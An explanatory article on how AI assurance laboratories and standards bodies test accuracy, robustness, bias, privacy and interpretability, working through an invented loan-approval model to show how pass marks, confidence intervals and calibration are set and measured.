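# How AI assurance laboratories test accuracy, robustness, bias, privacy and interpretability, and how they reach a verdict

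## What an AI assurance laboratory is and what it tests

AI assurance is the work of gathering and assessing evidence that an AI system has the properties its makers claim. An assurance laboratory is an organisation that tests AI systems, usually ones it did not build, and reports on them. Its client might be a hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool, or a developer who wants an outside report to show to customers and regulators. Laboratories differ in which properties they test, but most include accuracy, stability when the inputs change, resistance to attack, equal treatment of different groups of people, protection of personal data, and some way of explaining the outputs. A system can do well on one property and badly on another, so laboratories test several together.

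The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means collecting data on how the system functions. Evaluating means comparing those data with a benchmark, such as one in a technical standard. Communicating covers written reports, dashboards and, in the longer term, certificates. For example, finding that a speech recogniser gets one word in twenty wrong is a measurement. Whether that error rate is good enough depends on whether the system is captioning a football match or taking down a prescription, and more testing will not settle that. This is why the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

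### Assurance and audit

The term "assurance" and the usual distinction between assurance and audit both come from accountancy. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) explain how the two differ in accounting. An auditor reviews a business's statements, reports and records to check that they match what the business did. An assurance provider does this too, but also examines the processes that produced the records by asking employees for feedback, watching how the organisation behaves and looking at its quality controls.

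In AI, audits and assurance differ in three ways. An audit examines a system's outcomes, while assurance also examines the process that led to them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, but assurance can run through the whole life of the system. Audits are also more punitive, looking for faults and broken rules, while assurance is supposed to help the builders fix problems. Kim and colleagues treat the audit as one large component of assurance. In their own assurance procedure, an assessor interviews everyone with a stake in the system, from leaders to end-users, and grades each stage of its development against a table of good practice. They have tried it on two real systems, a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance, and they describe the evidence for it as early.

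Many people do not follow this usage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers used "audit" for end-to-end reviews that include the development process, which they themselves call assurance. The UK government counts bias audits and compliance audits as assurance techniques, alongside risk assessments, impact assessments and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). A report's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Readers can learn more by checking whether the testers examined only the system's outputs or also how its builders chose the data, made design decisions and planned for monitoring.

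Under the stricter definition, much laboratory work is auditing, because feeding examples to a finished model and counting the failures is a way of studying outcomes. Such testing becomes assurance in the full sense only as part of a wider inquiry.

### The Melbourne laboratory

The AI Assurance Lab at the University of Melbourne is a useful main example because its remit is broad and its categories are explicit. According to the University of Melbourne's *About us* page, the lab validates AI technologies under four headings:

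- quality, which takes in accuracy, robustness, interpretability, usability and bias;
- safety, meaning the response to attacks or manipulation by adversaries;
- privacy;
- reliability, meaning sensitivity to perturbations (small changes) in the inputs and the environment.

The University of Melbourne lists four testbeds, which are standing set-ups for running one kind of test on many models. Staff use the explanation testbed to generate explanations of a model that a person can follow. The privacy testbed produces examples for checking whether an attacker could extract private information that a model absorbed from its training data. The adversarial testbeds produce adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. The lab uses them to test resistance to attacks and to "distribution shifts", where the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The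 variation testbeds produce new types of input, with no attacker involved.

In privacy, adversarial and variation testing, the laboratory makes difficult inputs, feeds them to the model and records what happens. Explanation testing instead produces an explanation, which then has to be checked because it may be untrue or unusable.

The testbeds do not match the headings exactly. The lab lists accuracy, usability and bias under quality, but none of the testbeds is specifically for any of them. The gap is easier to explain for accuracy, because measuring it requires real cases with known answers rather than specially generated ones. For bias, the lab draws on the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, which has fairness as one of its four themes. The lab also assesses whether training datasets are appropriate, and the University of Melbourne's *AI Assurance and Trust*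 page offers industry "conformance checking" of processes that involve AI. Both services examine more than outcomes, which is work that Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance.

The lab does research as well as testing. About 40 academic staff supply its expertise in machine learning and related fields such as software engineering and human-computer interaction. Australia's defence department, through its Next Generation Technology Fund, supported the university's work on attacks against AI systems. That work produced tools for contaminating training data, crafting inputs that fool a system, and extracting private information from a model. The lab's privacy researchers have held contracts with organisations including the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Facebook and Transport for New South Wales. According to the University of Melbourne's *Industry engagement* page, the lab offers organisations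 training, consulting, student feasibility studies and longer research partnerships.

The university publicly describes the lab's aims and methods, including the kinds of test it runs. It appears not to publish the scores a system needs to pass or the results of tests for clients, so outsiders can't tell how many systems fail.

### Three other laboratories

France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, is closer to an industrial test house. It has run an AI evaluation laboratory since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations of products such as surveillance cameras, voice assistants and medical devices. It tests robots on three platforms of increasing realism. On the simulation platform, engineers can run a device's software through several million variations of its surroundings and repeat any of them exactly. But when the robot itself is simulated, they are evaluating only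 the algorithm, without the processing delays of the real machine. On the immersion platform, they put the physical robot in front of a 300-degree screen and track its movements, so the results also reflect its onboard computing power and battery life. The third platform is a physical space with rough ground, mazes, door handles, valves and a climate chamber.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in March 2024. MITRE (2024) defines AI assurance as a process of discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. Unlike Melbourne, it has published short accounts of finished cases. In one, MITRE's team tested a microscope with built-in AI that helps pathologists diagnose cancer. The team wrote software that altered the images in ways a working microscope might, through poor focus, uneven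 lighting, colour distortion from the lenses or a dark halo at the edges. These changes caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells, and MITRE suggested that the company refine the product before clinical use. In a review of systems for checking identity documents, the team found, among other risks, that face verification worked better for some demographic groups than for others.

MITRE's third case is a hospital robot that finds a patient's room, confirms who the patient is and measures vital signs without contact. The team identified 58 risks, ranked misidentifying the patient and getting lost highest, and then added more identity checks and better navigation software. This looks like assurance in the constructive sense, though it was less independent than the microscope test because MITRE had written the robot's autonomy software.

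A healthcare AI assurance laboratory modelled on the MITRE lab opened at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts in April 2024.

### The same words for different tests

These laboratories test for much the same things under different names. Melbourne uses "safety" for concerns about attackers, whereas MITRE calls a system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and puts resistance to tampering under "secure". Melbourne lists robustness and sensitivity to perturbations separately, the first under quality and the second under reliability, yet it also describes its variation testbeds as a test of robustness.

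The relevant international standard is ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A quality model is a structured list of characteristics and sub-characteristics that developers and testers use as a common vocabulary and as a check for gaps in their own requirements. The draft second edition, which the European standards body CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), lists robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of correctness "under any circumstances".

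TS 25058, a companion guide to evaluation (ISO, 2024), also places robustness under reliability. It defines robustness broadly, covering performance across normal operating conditions, endurance of rare and abnormal events, and the handling of attacks. The Melbourne scheme splits these between reliability and safety. The comparison below shows where each scheme places the main kinds of test.

| What the testers examine | University of Melbourne | MITRE | Draft ISO/IEC 25059, from CEN |
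|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | Quality | No group of its own | Functional suitability |
| Changed inputs or surroundings, no attacker | Reliability | Robust | Reliability |
| Deliberate attack | Safety | Secure | Security and reliability |
| Differences between groups of people | Quality | Equitable | Societal and ethical risk mitigation |
| Personal data | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Security; societal and ethical risk mitigation |
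| Explanations | Quality | Interpretable | Societal and ethical risk mitigation |

Depending on who wrote it, "the system passed robustness testing" could mean that the system coped with blurred photographs or that it withstood a determined attacker. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

ISO's treatment of correctness is more helpful. Its general standard for software defines functional correctness as the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision its users need. ISO modified this entry for AI because AI systems, especially those using machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page from a software-architecture project. In the draft second edition, the definition keeps its old wording and the change is in the note beneath it, but it still affects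 what a laboratory has to do. A payroll program that miscalculates one salary has a defect that should be fixed, whereas a model that misreads one X-ray may be making an error of the kind and frequency that everyone expected. The tester therefore has to estimate how often errors occur, and on which cases, and somebody has to decide how many are tolerable. In its introduction to the first edition, ISO (2023) explains that AI systems are different partly because they can work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results, and adapt during operation.

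The standard is being revised. The first edition dates from June 2023, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) adopted it in Europe unchanged. National standards bodies voted on the draft of the second edition between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026, and ISO lists the vote as closed. By September 2026 arc42 listed a final draft, the last stage before publication, as the upcoming replacement. The 2023 edition remains current until the new one is published. The new edition adds a model for the quality of AI services and an entry for environmental sustainability, but keeps robustness in the same place. ISO has also marked the companion guide for revision. The guide gives no thresholds because suitable values differ from system to system, so a laboratory that follows it must still get its pass marks elsewhere.

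### An invented credit model and the basic terms

An invented example helps keep the terms apart. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications, and sends the model to an assurance laboratory. The laboratory has the records of 2,000 past applicants, of whom 1,240 repaid their loans and 760 did not. Of the same 2,000, 1,800 belong to group A and 200 to a smaller group B. The outcome is known for every applicant, so the lender must have granted all 2,000 loans. Real lenders seldom have such complete records, because they do not find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

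The model is a mathematical function, learned from data, that takes in a loan applicant's details and returns an answer. The system includes the model and everything around it, such as the application form, the software that fetches a credit history, and the loan officer who may overrule the result. Kim and colleagues adopt the OECD definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Laboratories often test the model and then report on the system, which can leave faults outside the model undetected. In the microscope case, MITRE's software imitated poor focus and uneven lighting, which in real use would arise in the microscope and not in the model.

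Training data are the examples the model learned from, here an earlier set of borrowers. Test data, here the 2,000 applicants, are examples its builders kept out of training so that the model cannot succeed on them from memory. Developers often also keep validation data for choosing between candidate models. ISO recommends building all three sets from different data and making the validation and test sets representative of real operating conditions.

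The credit model is a classifier, meaning that it puts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, here "approve" and "refuse". A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, produces open-ended text, so a tester first has to decide what counts as a right answer.

A classifier with two categories can make two kinds of error. In lending, if "approve" is the positive answer, a false positive is an applicant whom the model approves but who then fails to repay, and a false negative is an applicant whom it refuses but who would have repaid. False positives mostly hurt the lender, while false negatives mostly hurt creditworthy applicants. Some lenders treat default as the positive answer instead, so it helps to check which convention each report uses before comparing them.

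Testers also differ in how much access they have to a system. With black-box access, the laboratory can only submit applications and read the decisions. White-box access also lets it inspect the model's internals, including the numerical parameters set during training. Some tests require white-box access, which a client may not grant if it wants to protect its trade secrets.

The remaining terms are listed below, with what each would mean for the credit model. "Robustness" on its own is not included because the laboratories use it for too many things. Two narrower terms replace it, distinguished by whether anyone is trying to make the system fail.

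| Term | Meaning | For the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A property on which the laboratory judges the system | Accuracy, or privacy |
| Metric | The number that measures a criterion | The share of the 2,000 decisions that are correct |
| Pass mark | The value a metric must reach, which the laboratory fixes before testing | A minimum share of correct decisions |
| Test set | Examples kept out of training and used only to measure the system | The 2,000 past applicants |
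| Confidence interval | The range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result, given the sample size | Wider for the 200 people in group B than for the 1,800 in group A, if their error rates are similar |
| Sensitivity to variation | How much outputs change when inputs or surroundings change without hostile intent | Whether rounding an income to the nearest hundred alters the decision |
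| Adversarial robustness | How well the system performs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail | Whether an applicant can win approval by adjusting a few answers |
| Threat model | A statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change | An applicant who wants a loan, cannot see the model, and can misstate their job but not their credit history |
| Bias | A systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people, or in its errors about them | Refusing creditworthy people in group B more often than those in group A |
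| Membership inference | Working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | Learning that a particular person once borrowed from this lender |
| Differential privacy | A mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an organisation releases | A model that would be nearly the same had any one borrower been left out of training |
| Faithfulness | The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output | Whether "refused because of low income" names the factor that drove the refusal |
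| Aggregation rule | The rule that turns results on several criteria into one score or verdict | A weighted average of the accuracy, bias and privacy results |
| Gate | A criterion that the system must pass whatever its results on the others | No approval for a model that fails on bias, however accurate it is |

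## Turning a system's intended use into tests with pass marks

Before testing a system, a laboratory has to decide which tests to run and what counts as passing, starting from the system's intended use. These decisions can affect the verdict as much as the measurements do.

### The planning steps

The first step is to write down what the system is for and the conditions in which people will use it. For the credit model, a lender might write that it uses the model to approve or refuse personal loans for adults who apply online, and that a loan officer can overrule it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has developers write a short profile of this kind for an outside assessor. The profile covers the problem the system solves, its inputs and outputs, any larger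 system around it, how far people operate or supervise it, and the settings in which nobody should use it. The lender's profile might rule out business loans, if the model learned only from personal ones.

If the statement of use is wrong, careful testing won't fix the assessment. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, distinguish validation from verification. Validation checks that the system meets its user's needs, while verification checks that the builders followed the specification. Suppose the lender asked for a model that predicts whether people will keep up repayments for one year, but its loans run for five. The model could pass verification but fail validation, because the lender needs predictions for all five years.

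The next step is to list what could go wrong and who would be harmed. A lender that considered only its own losses would list defaults and applicants who cheat. It would miss the harms to applicants, such as wrongful refusals, worse treatment of group B and refusal letters that give a false reason. It would also miss the harm to past borrowers if the model revealed that they once took out a loan.

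The testers then choose criteria to match the most serious risks and decide how thoroughly to test each one. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, ties the depth of testing to the system's possible impact. An assistant that corrects typing errors needs less testing than a system that diagnoses illness. The framework recommends an initial risk rating based on factors such as legal rights, safety, the scale of use and the novelty of the technology.

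Each criterion needs a metric, and the choice of metric can decide the result. Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 possible definitions of fairness for a system that sorts people into two categories. A tester who chose among them after seeing the results could probably find one that the model satisfied. Pass marks carry the same risk, since someone who has just measured 88% accuracy may find it easy to argue that 85% is enough. Under the UK framework, teams therefore record their targets, such as a maximum error rate or response time, at the very start of a project. The plan should also specify whether the pass mark applies to the measured figure or to the bottom of its confidence interval, which is stricter.

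The laboratory and the client also need to agree on access and data. Some tests need white-box access, and the laboratory needs some assurance that the builders did not train the model on the test records. Adel and colleagues suggest asking both "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?" Loan records from twenty years ago might contain no errors and still be the wrong data for today's applicants. The UK framework gives the example of a rule that no group should make up less than 15% of a dataset. Group B makes up 10% of the credit model's 2,000 test records, so under that rule the laboratory would have to find more records from that group.

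The plan must identify the exact version under test. For the credit model, that means the model file, the software that prepares its inputs and any cut-off score for approval, because a change to any of them could change decisions. The plan must also state which components count as part of the system. In a self-driving car, Poretschkin and colleagues would count software that checks the pedestrian detector's outputs as part of the AI application, but not the software that plans the route. They also ask whether the model keeps learning in use. If it does, the results apply only to the version tested, and someone will have to decide when to test again.

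Finally, the plan should state in advance what the report will leave out, which might include how often loan officers overrule the credit model and technical details the client wants to keep secret. Otherwise, a reader who finds no privacy result can't tell whether the laboratory never ran the test or the client asked it to drop a bad result.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin and colleagues turn these steps into a formal procedure that divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a failure could cause. If the rating is low, the assessor records the reasons and skips the dimension. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs did no harm, the owner could replace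 the system with one that gave random answers.

For fairness, the catalogue places automated credit lending, visa decisions and school admissions in the high category, speech recognition in the medium category and personalised advertising in the low category. The low rating for advertising is debatable, since advertisements for jobs or housing can affect people's opportunities.

After the rating, the assessor derives measurable targets from the risks, then draws a conclusion from the evidence. The table shows this procedure applied to the fairness of the credit model.

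| Step | What it involves | For the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Protection need | Rate it low, medium or high, and give reasons | High |
| Risk analysis | Identify who could face unfair treatment, and which differences in treatment are justified | Low income may justify a refusal; membership of group B does not |
| Criteria | Choose a metric and a target range, and justify both | Ratio of the groups' approval rates, at least 0.80 |
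| Measures | Document tests, steps to reduce the risk and plans for monitoring | Rebalanced training data, tests on unseen applicants, regular checks on approvals |
| Overall assessment | Compare the evidence with the targets and record any shortfall | Whether the measured ratio reached 0.80 |
| Summary | Judge the remaining risk negligible, acceptable or unacceptable | Whether any remaining disadvantage to group B is tolerable |

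A system can miss a target without automatically failing, so the targets are softer than strict pass marks. The assessor records the gap and may accept it at the end, for instance if closing it would do more harm in another dimension.

Like ISO's guide to evaluation, and for the same reason, the catalogue sets no universal thresholds. Some mistakes that are tolerable in software that suggests how to finish a handwritten word would be unacceptable in software that verifies signatures on contracts. Without universal thresholds, two competent assessors could set different targets for the same system. The main protection against this is the written justification, which another expert can challenge.

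In a Fraunhofer-style assessment, the assessor may rely on the developer's documented test results, but Poretschkin and colleagues say independent tests give more assurance, so it matters who ran them. A system can also get a positive assessment before launch partly because of planned monitoring. Someone must then confirm that the monitoring takes place.

### The ISO standard for testing AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing published in November (ISO, 2025), explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify a system's risks, including those from its development and maintenance, and use them to select tests.

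The ISO final draft separates tests of data quality from tests of the model, and includes an example risk assessment. For the credit model, one risk is that some applicants enter monthly income and others annual income, which calls for a test of the data. Another is that the model refuses too many people in group B, which calls for a test of the model. The draft is more useful for choosing tests than for setting pass marks, and has no clause dedicated to the latter.

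ISO has planned three companion parts, and none appears to be finished:

- Part 3 covers verification and validation. ISO sent the first draft back to the committee in October 2025 and registered a second draft in February 2026. The webstore of ANSI, the American standards body, also lists it as a 2026 draft.
- Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers play the role of attackers. Work began in April 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from the German standards body, which still lists it as an approved work item.
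- Part 8 covers generative AI systems that take text and produce text. ISO lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft.

A laboratory testing a chatbot can use the general overview, but no part of the series written for such systems is finished yet.

### What the law requires

AI laws seldom set a numerical pass mark, although a number in law would be the most authoritative source for one. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. Under the Australian government's *Statement 28*, agencies must test response times under load, inject faults and run stress tests over an extended period, but the statement sets no numerical thresholds. Agencies "should"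 also do adversarial testing.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament postponed them by adopting an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I start on 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

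These are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025.

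In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies doing the work, announced an exceptional measure to speed it up. If a draft gets a positive result in the consultation of national members, the two bodies skip the final formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A first edition can therefore appear with known objections unresolved.

One harmonised standard is in place so far. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286:2026. The standard covers an AI provider's quality management system. It can't provide the missing pass mark, because a lender's supplier could have excellent management procedures and still sell an inaccurate model.

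The standards closest to Article 15 are still in development. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management and trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness series has a separate part on accuracy. That part is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it seems unlikely to set one accuracy figure for lending. The openness of the standards process is also in dispute, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, concerns a request for the Commission to make it more transparent.

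### Other sources of pass marks

Experts sometimes recommend minimum scores for a particular task. Poretschkin and colleagues cite an example from Germany's AI standardisation roadmap, which uses the BLEU score to rate machine translation. BLEU rates a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. The roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, where a mistake could do more harm.

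Another sensible option is to compare the system with whatever it would replace, such as human staff or an older model, but the comparison has to be fair. The lender's staff approved all 2,000 applicants in the credit model's test set, and 1,240 of them repaid, so the staff appear to have been right 62% of the time. This understates their skill, because the test set leaves out everyone they refused, including people who would have defaulted. A fairer test would give loan officers the same applications as the model, without telling them the outcomes. The 62% is still a useful floor, since a model that approved everyone in the test set would achieve it.

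The cost of errors can also determine a pass mark. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default. It needs five repaid loans to cover each default, so the pass mark for breaking even is repayment by at least five in six approved applicants, or about 83%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this pass mark because it counts both kinds of error equally. Two models could each make 200 mistakes on the 2,000 applications, but the lender would lose $1 million if one model's mistakes were all approvals of people who defaulted, and $200,000 in earnings if the other's were all refusals of people who would have repaid. These figures cover only the lender's losses, not the harm to people who were wrongly refused.

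When none of these methods produces a pass mark, the laboratory has to negotiate one with the client. Clients often know best what they need, and Adel and colleagues give the example of a clinician specifying how accurate a medical model must be. But a client that wants a favourable report has a reason to ask for a low pass mark, and the people affected by the system may have no say. A laboratory can reduce this problem by recording the date and reasons for each pass mark and publishing them with the result.

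For the credit model, the laboratory and the lender agree on two pass marks before testing starts:

- **Accuracy of at least 90%.** At most 200 of the 2,000 decisions can be wrong. This is a negotiated figure, well above the 62% from approving everyone.
- **A ratio of group approval rates of at least 0.80.** This is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. If the model approved half of group A, it would have to approve at least 40% of group B. The number comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American guidelines on hiring, so its use in lending is a choice that the laboratory has to justify.

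Both pass marks apply to the measured figures, and the laboratory will report confidence intervals beside them.

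## Measuring accuracy

To measure accuracy, a laboratory gives the model cases with known answers and counts how many it gets right. Most of the skill is in choosing the cases and working out how well the result applies to other cases.

### Building the test set

The test cases should resemble the ones the system will handle in use. The most reliable method is to define the population of those cases, such as all online applications for a personal loan in a given year, and draw from it at random. If an important kind of case is rare, the laboratory can draw extra examples and weight the results so that each kind counts according to its share of the population.

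Testers often use whatever data is easiest to get. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are published test sets with a fixed way of scoring. Of these, 12.3% took their questions only from readily available data, and 17.1% used at least some random sampling. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from a maths exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

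The credit model's test set has a similar flaw, because it leaves out applicants whom staff refused, while the model will judge everyone who applies. The lender could fill the gap by lending to a small random sample of all applicants, if it were willing to accept the extra defaults. Otherwise, the laboratory should say that its results apply only to applicants whom staff would have approved.

Each case also needs a label, which is the answer the laboratory treats as correct. For loans, the labels come from repayment records, though someone still has to decide whether a borrower who paid everything three months late counts as having repaid. For X-rays, they come from expert judgement, so a careful laboratory has at least two people label the same cases separately and checks how often they agree.

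The raw rate of agreement can overstate how well two assessors agree, because some of their answers will match by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 90% of scans healthy. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of scans (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the radiologists agreed on 90% of scans, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Bean and colleagues checked their own review this way by having 46 papers assessed twice, and got an average kappa of 0.524. Their version of kappa assumes random answers would be spread evenly over the options, so on a yes-or-no question 0.524 would correspond to about 76% agreement.

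Even careful checking can leave bad labels. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected from 1,699 after three software engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some automatic checks, for instance, required a function name that was missing from the problem description. OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the roughly 82 faulty problems it found make up 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem might therefore score only about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

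Finally, the test set must stay hidden from the developer. Leaks can be accidental, for example if a borrower with two loans appears in both the training and the test data. Repeated attempts can also produce a high score by luck. If a developer submitted 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 89%, and their mistakes were independent, there would be roughly an 80% chance of at least one version reaching 90% on a 2,000-case test. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the laboratory should still limit the number of attempts.

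The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building a service to test models on data that outsiders can't access. Under its July road map (NIST, 2026), data owners contribute the datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. In its *FAQs*, NIST tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

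### Accuracy, precision and recall

The credit model's results on the 2,000 applicants were:

| | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 1,125 | 45 | 1,170 |
| Refused by the model | 115 | 715 | 830 |
| Total | 1,240 | 760 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Here it is (1,125 + 715) / 2,000, or 92%, compared with 62% for approving everyone. That comparison matters because accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If only 1% of applicants defaulted, approving everyone would be 99% accurate without catching any defaults. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although a wrong approval costs the lender $5,000 and a wrong refusal costs $1,000.

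Precision is the share of positive answers that are correct. With "approve" as the positive answer, it is 1,125 / 1,170, or 96.2%, well above the 83% the lender needs to break even. A model could achieve higher precision by approving only the ten safest applicants and rejecting more than a thousand others who would have repaid.

Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, here 1,125 / 1,240, or 90.7%. It misleads in the opposite direction, because a model that approves everyone has a recall of 100%. Laboratories therefore usually report precision and recall together. Which matters more depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies, gives the example of hiring in *Best Practice* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators. An employer might favour recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or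 precision to filter out unqualified ones.

Precision also depends on who applies. Suppose the lender starts accepting applications from a riskier population, of whom only 20% would repay, and the model still approves 90.7% of good applicants and 5.9% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would approve about 181 who repay and 47 who don't. Precision would fall to 79%, and the lender would lose money even though the model was no worse at telling good applicants from bad ones. This is one reason to worry about a test set containing only people whom staff had approved.

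Precision and recall also depend on which answer the laboratory treats as positive. If it treated default as positive, the same 2,000 decisions would give a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 94.1%.

### Calibration

Many models give a probability as well as an answer. Levene's *Uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence and machine learning* uses the example of a weather app that attaches a percentage to its prediction of rain. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true. When the app gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time.

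The laboratory checks this by grouping cases with similar stated probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the observed frequency. Suppose the credit model gave 200 applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 170 (85%) repaid. The lender would have expected to earn an average of $400 per loan (0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000) but would have earned $100. The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, is the average gap across all the groups, weighted by the number of cases in each.

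A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that gave every applicant a 62% chance of repaying would be perfectly calibrated on this test set, but its predictions would not distinguish between applicants. An overall calibration figure can also hide errors that cancel out, such as probabilities too high for one group and too low for another.

### How certain is the 92%?

The lender cares less about these 2,000 applicants than about future ones. Another random draw of 2,000 similar people would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

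standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0061

In about 95% of such draws, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 92% plus or minus 1.2 percentage points, or about 90.8% to 93.2%.

The whole interval is above the 90% pass mark, so the model is unlikely to have passed by luck. If it had scored 92% on only 500 applicants, the interval would have run from 89.6% to 94.4%, and its true accuracy could plausibly have been below 90%. With a score of 92%, the test would need about 710 cases for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%.

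The laboratory and the lender agreed to apply the pass mark to the measured score, so a model with a true accuracy of 89.5% has about a one in four chance of passing. Applying it to the lower end instead would raise the number of correct decisions needed to pass from 1,800 to 1,825. That would be safer for the lender but harsher on developers, since a model with a true accuracy of 91% would fail nearly two times in three. The credit model, with 1,840 correct decisions, passes under both rules.

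The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for wrong labels or for the applicants whom staff refused.

The formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is also unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that on simulated tests of 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a different formula that gives about 84% to 100% for the same result. For the credit model, the Wilson interval is 90.7% to 93.1%, so with 2,000 cases the choice of formula makes little difference.

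Many evaluators report results without an uncertainty interval. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave a single figure with no measure of variability. Official guidance is still being developed; in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft that includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

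### The rule of three

Some failures should almost never happen, such as approving an applicant who is under 18. Suppose the laboratory submits *n* applications from under-18s and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

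When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the laboratory needs about 3,000 clean trials. If a single failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 4,700 trials.

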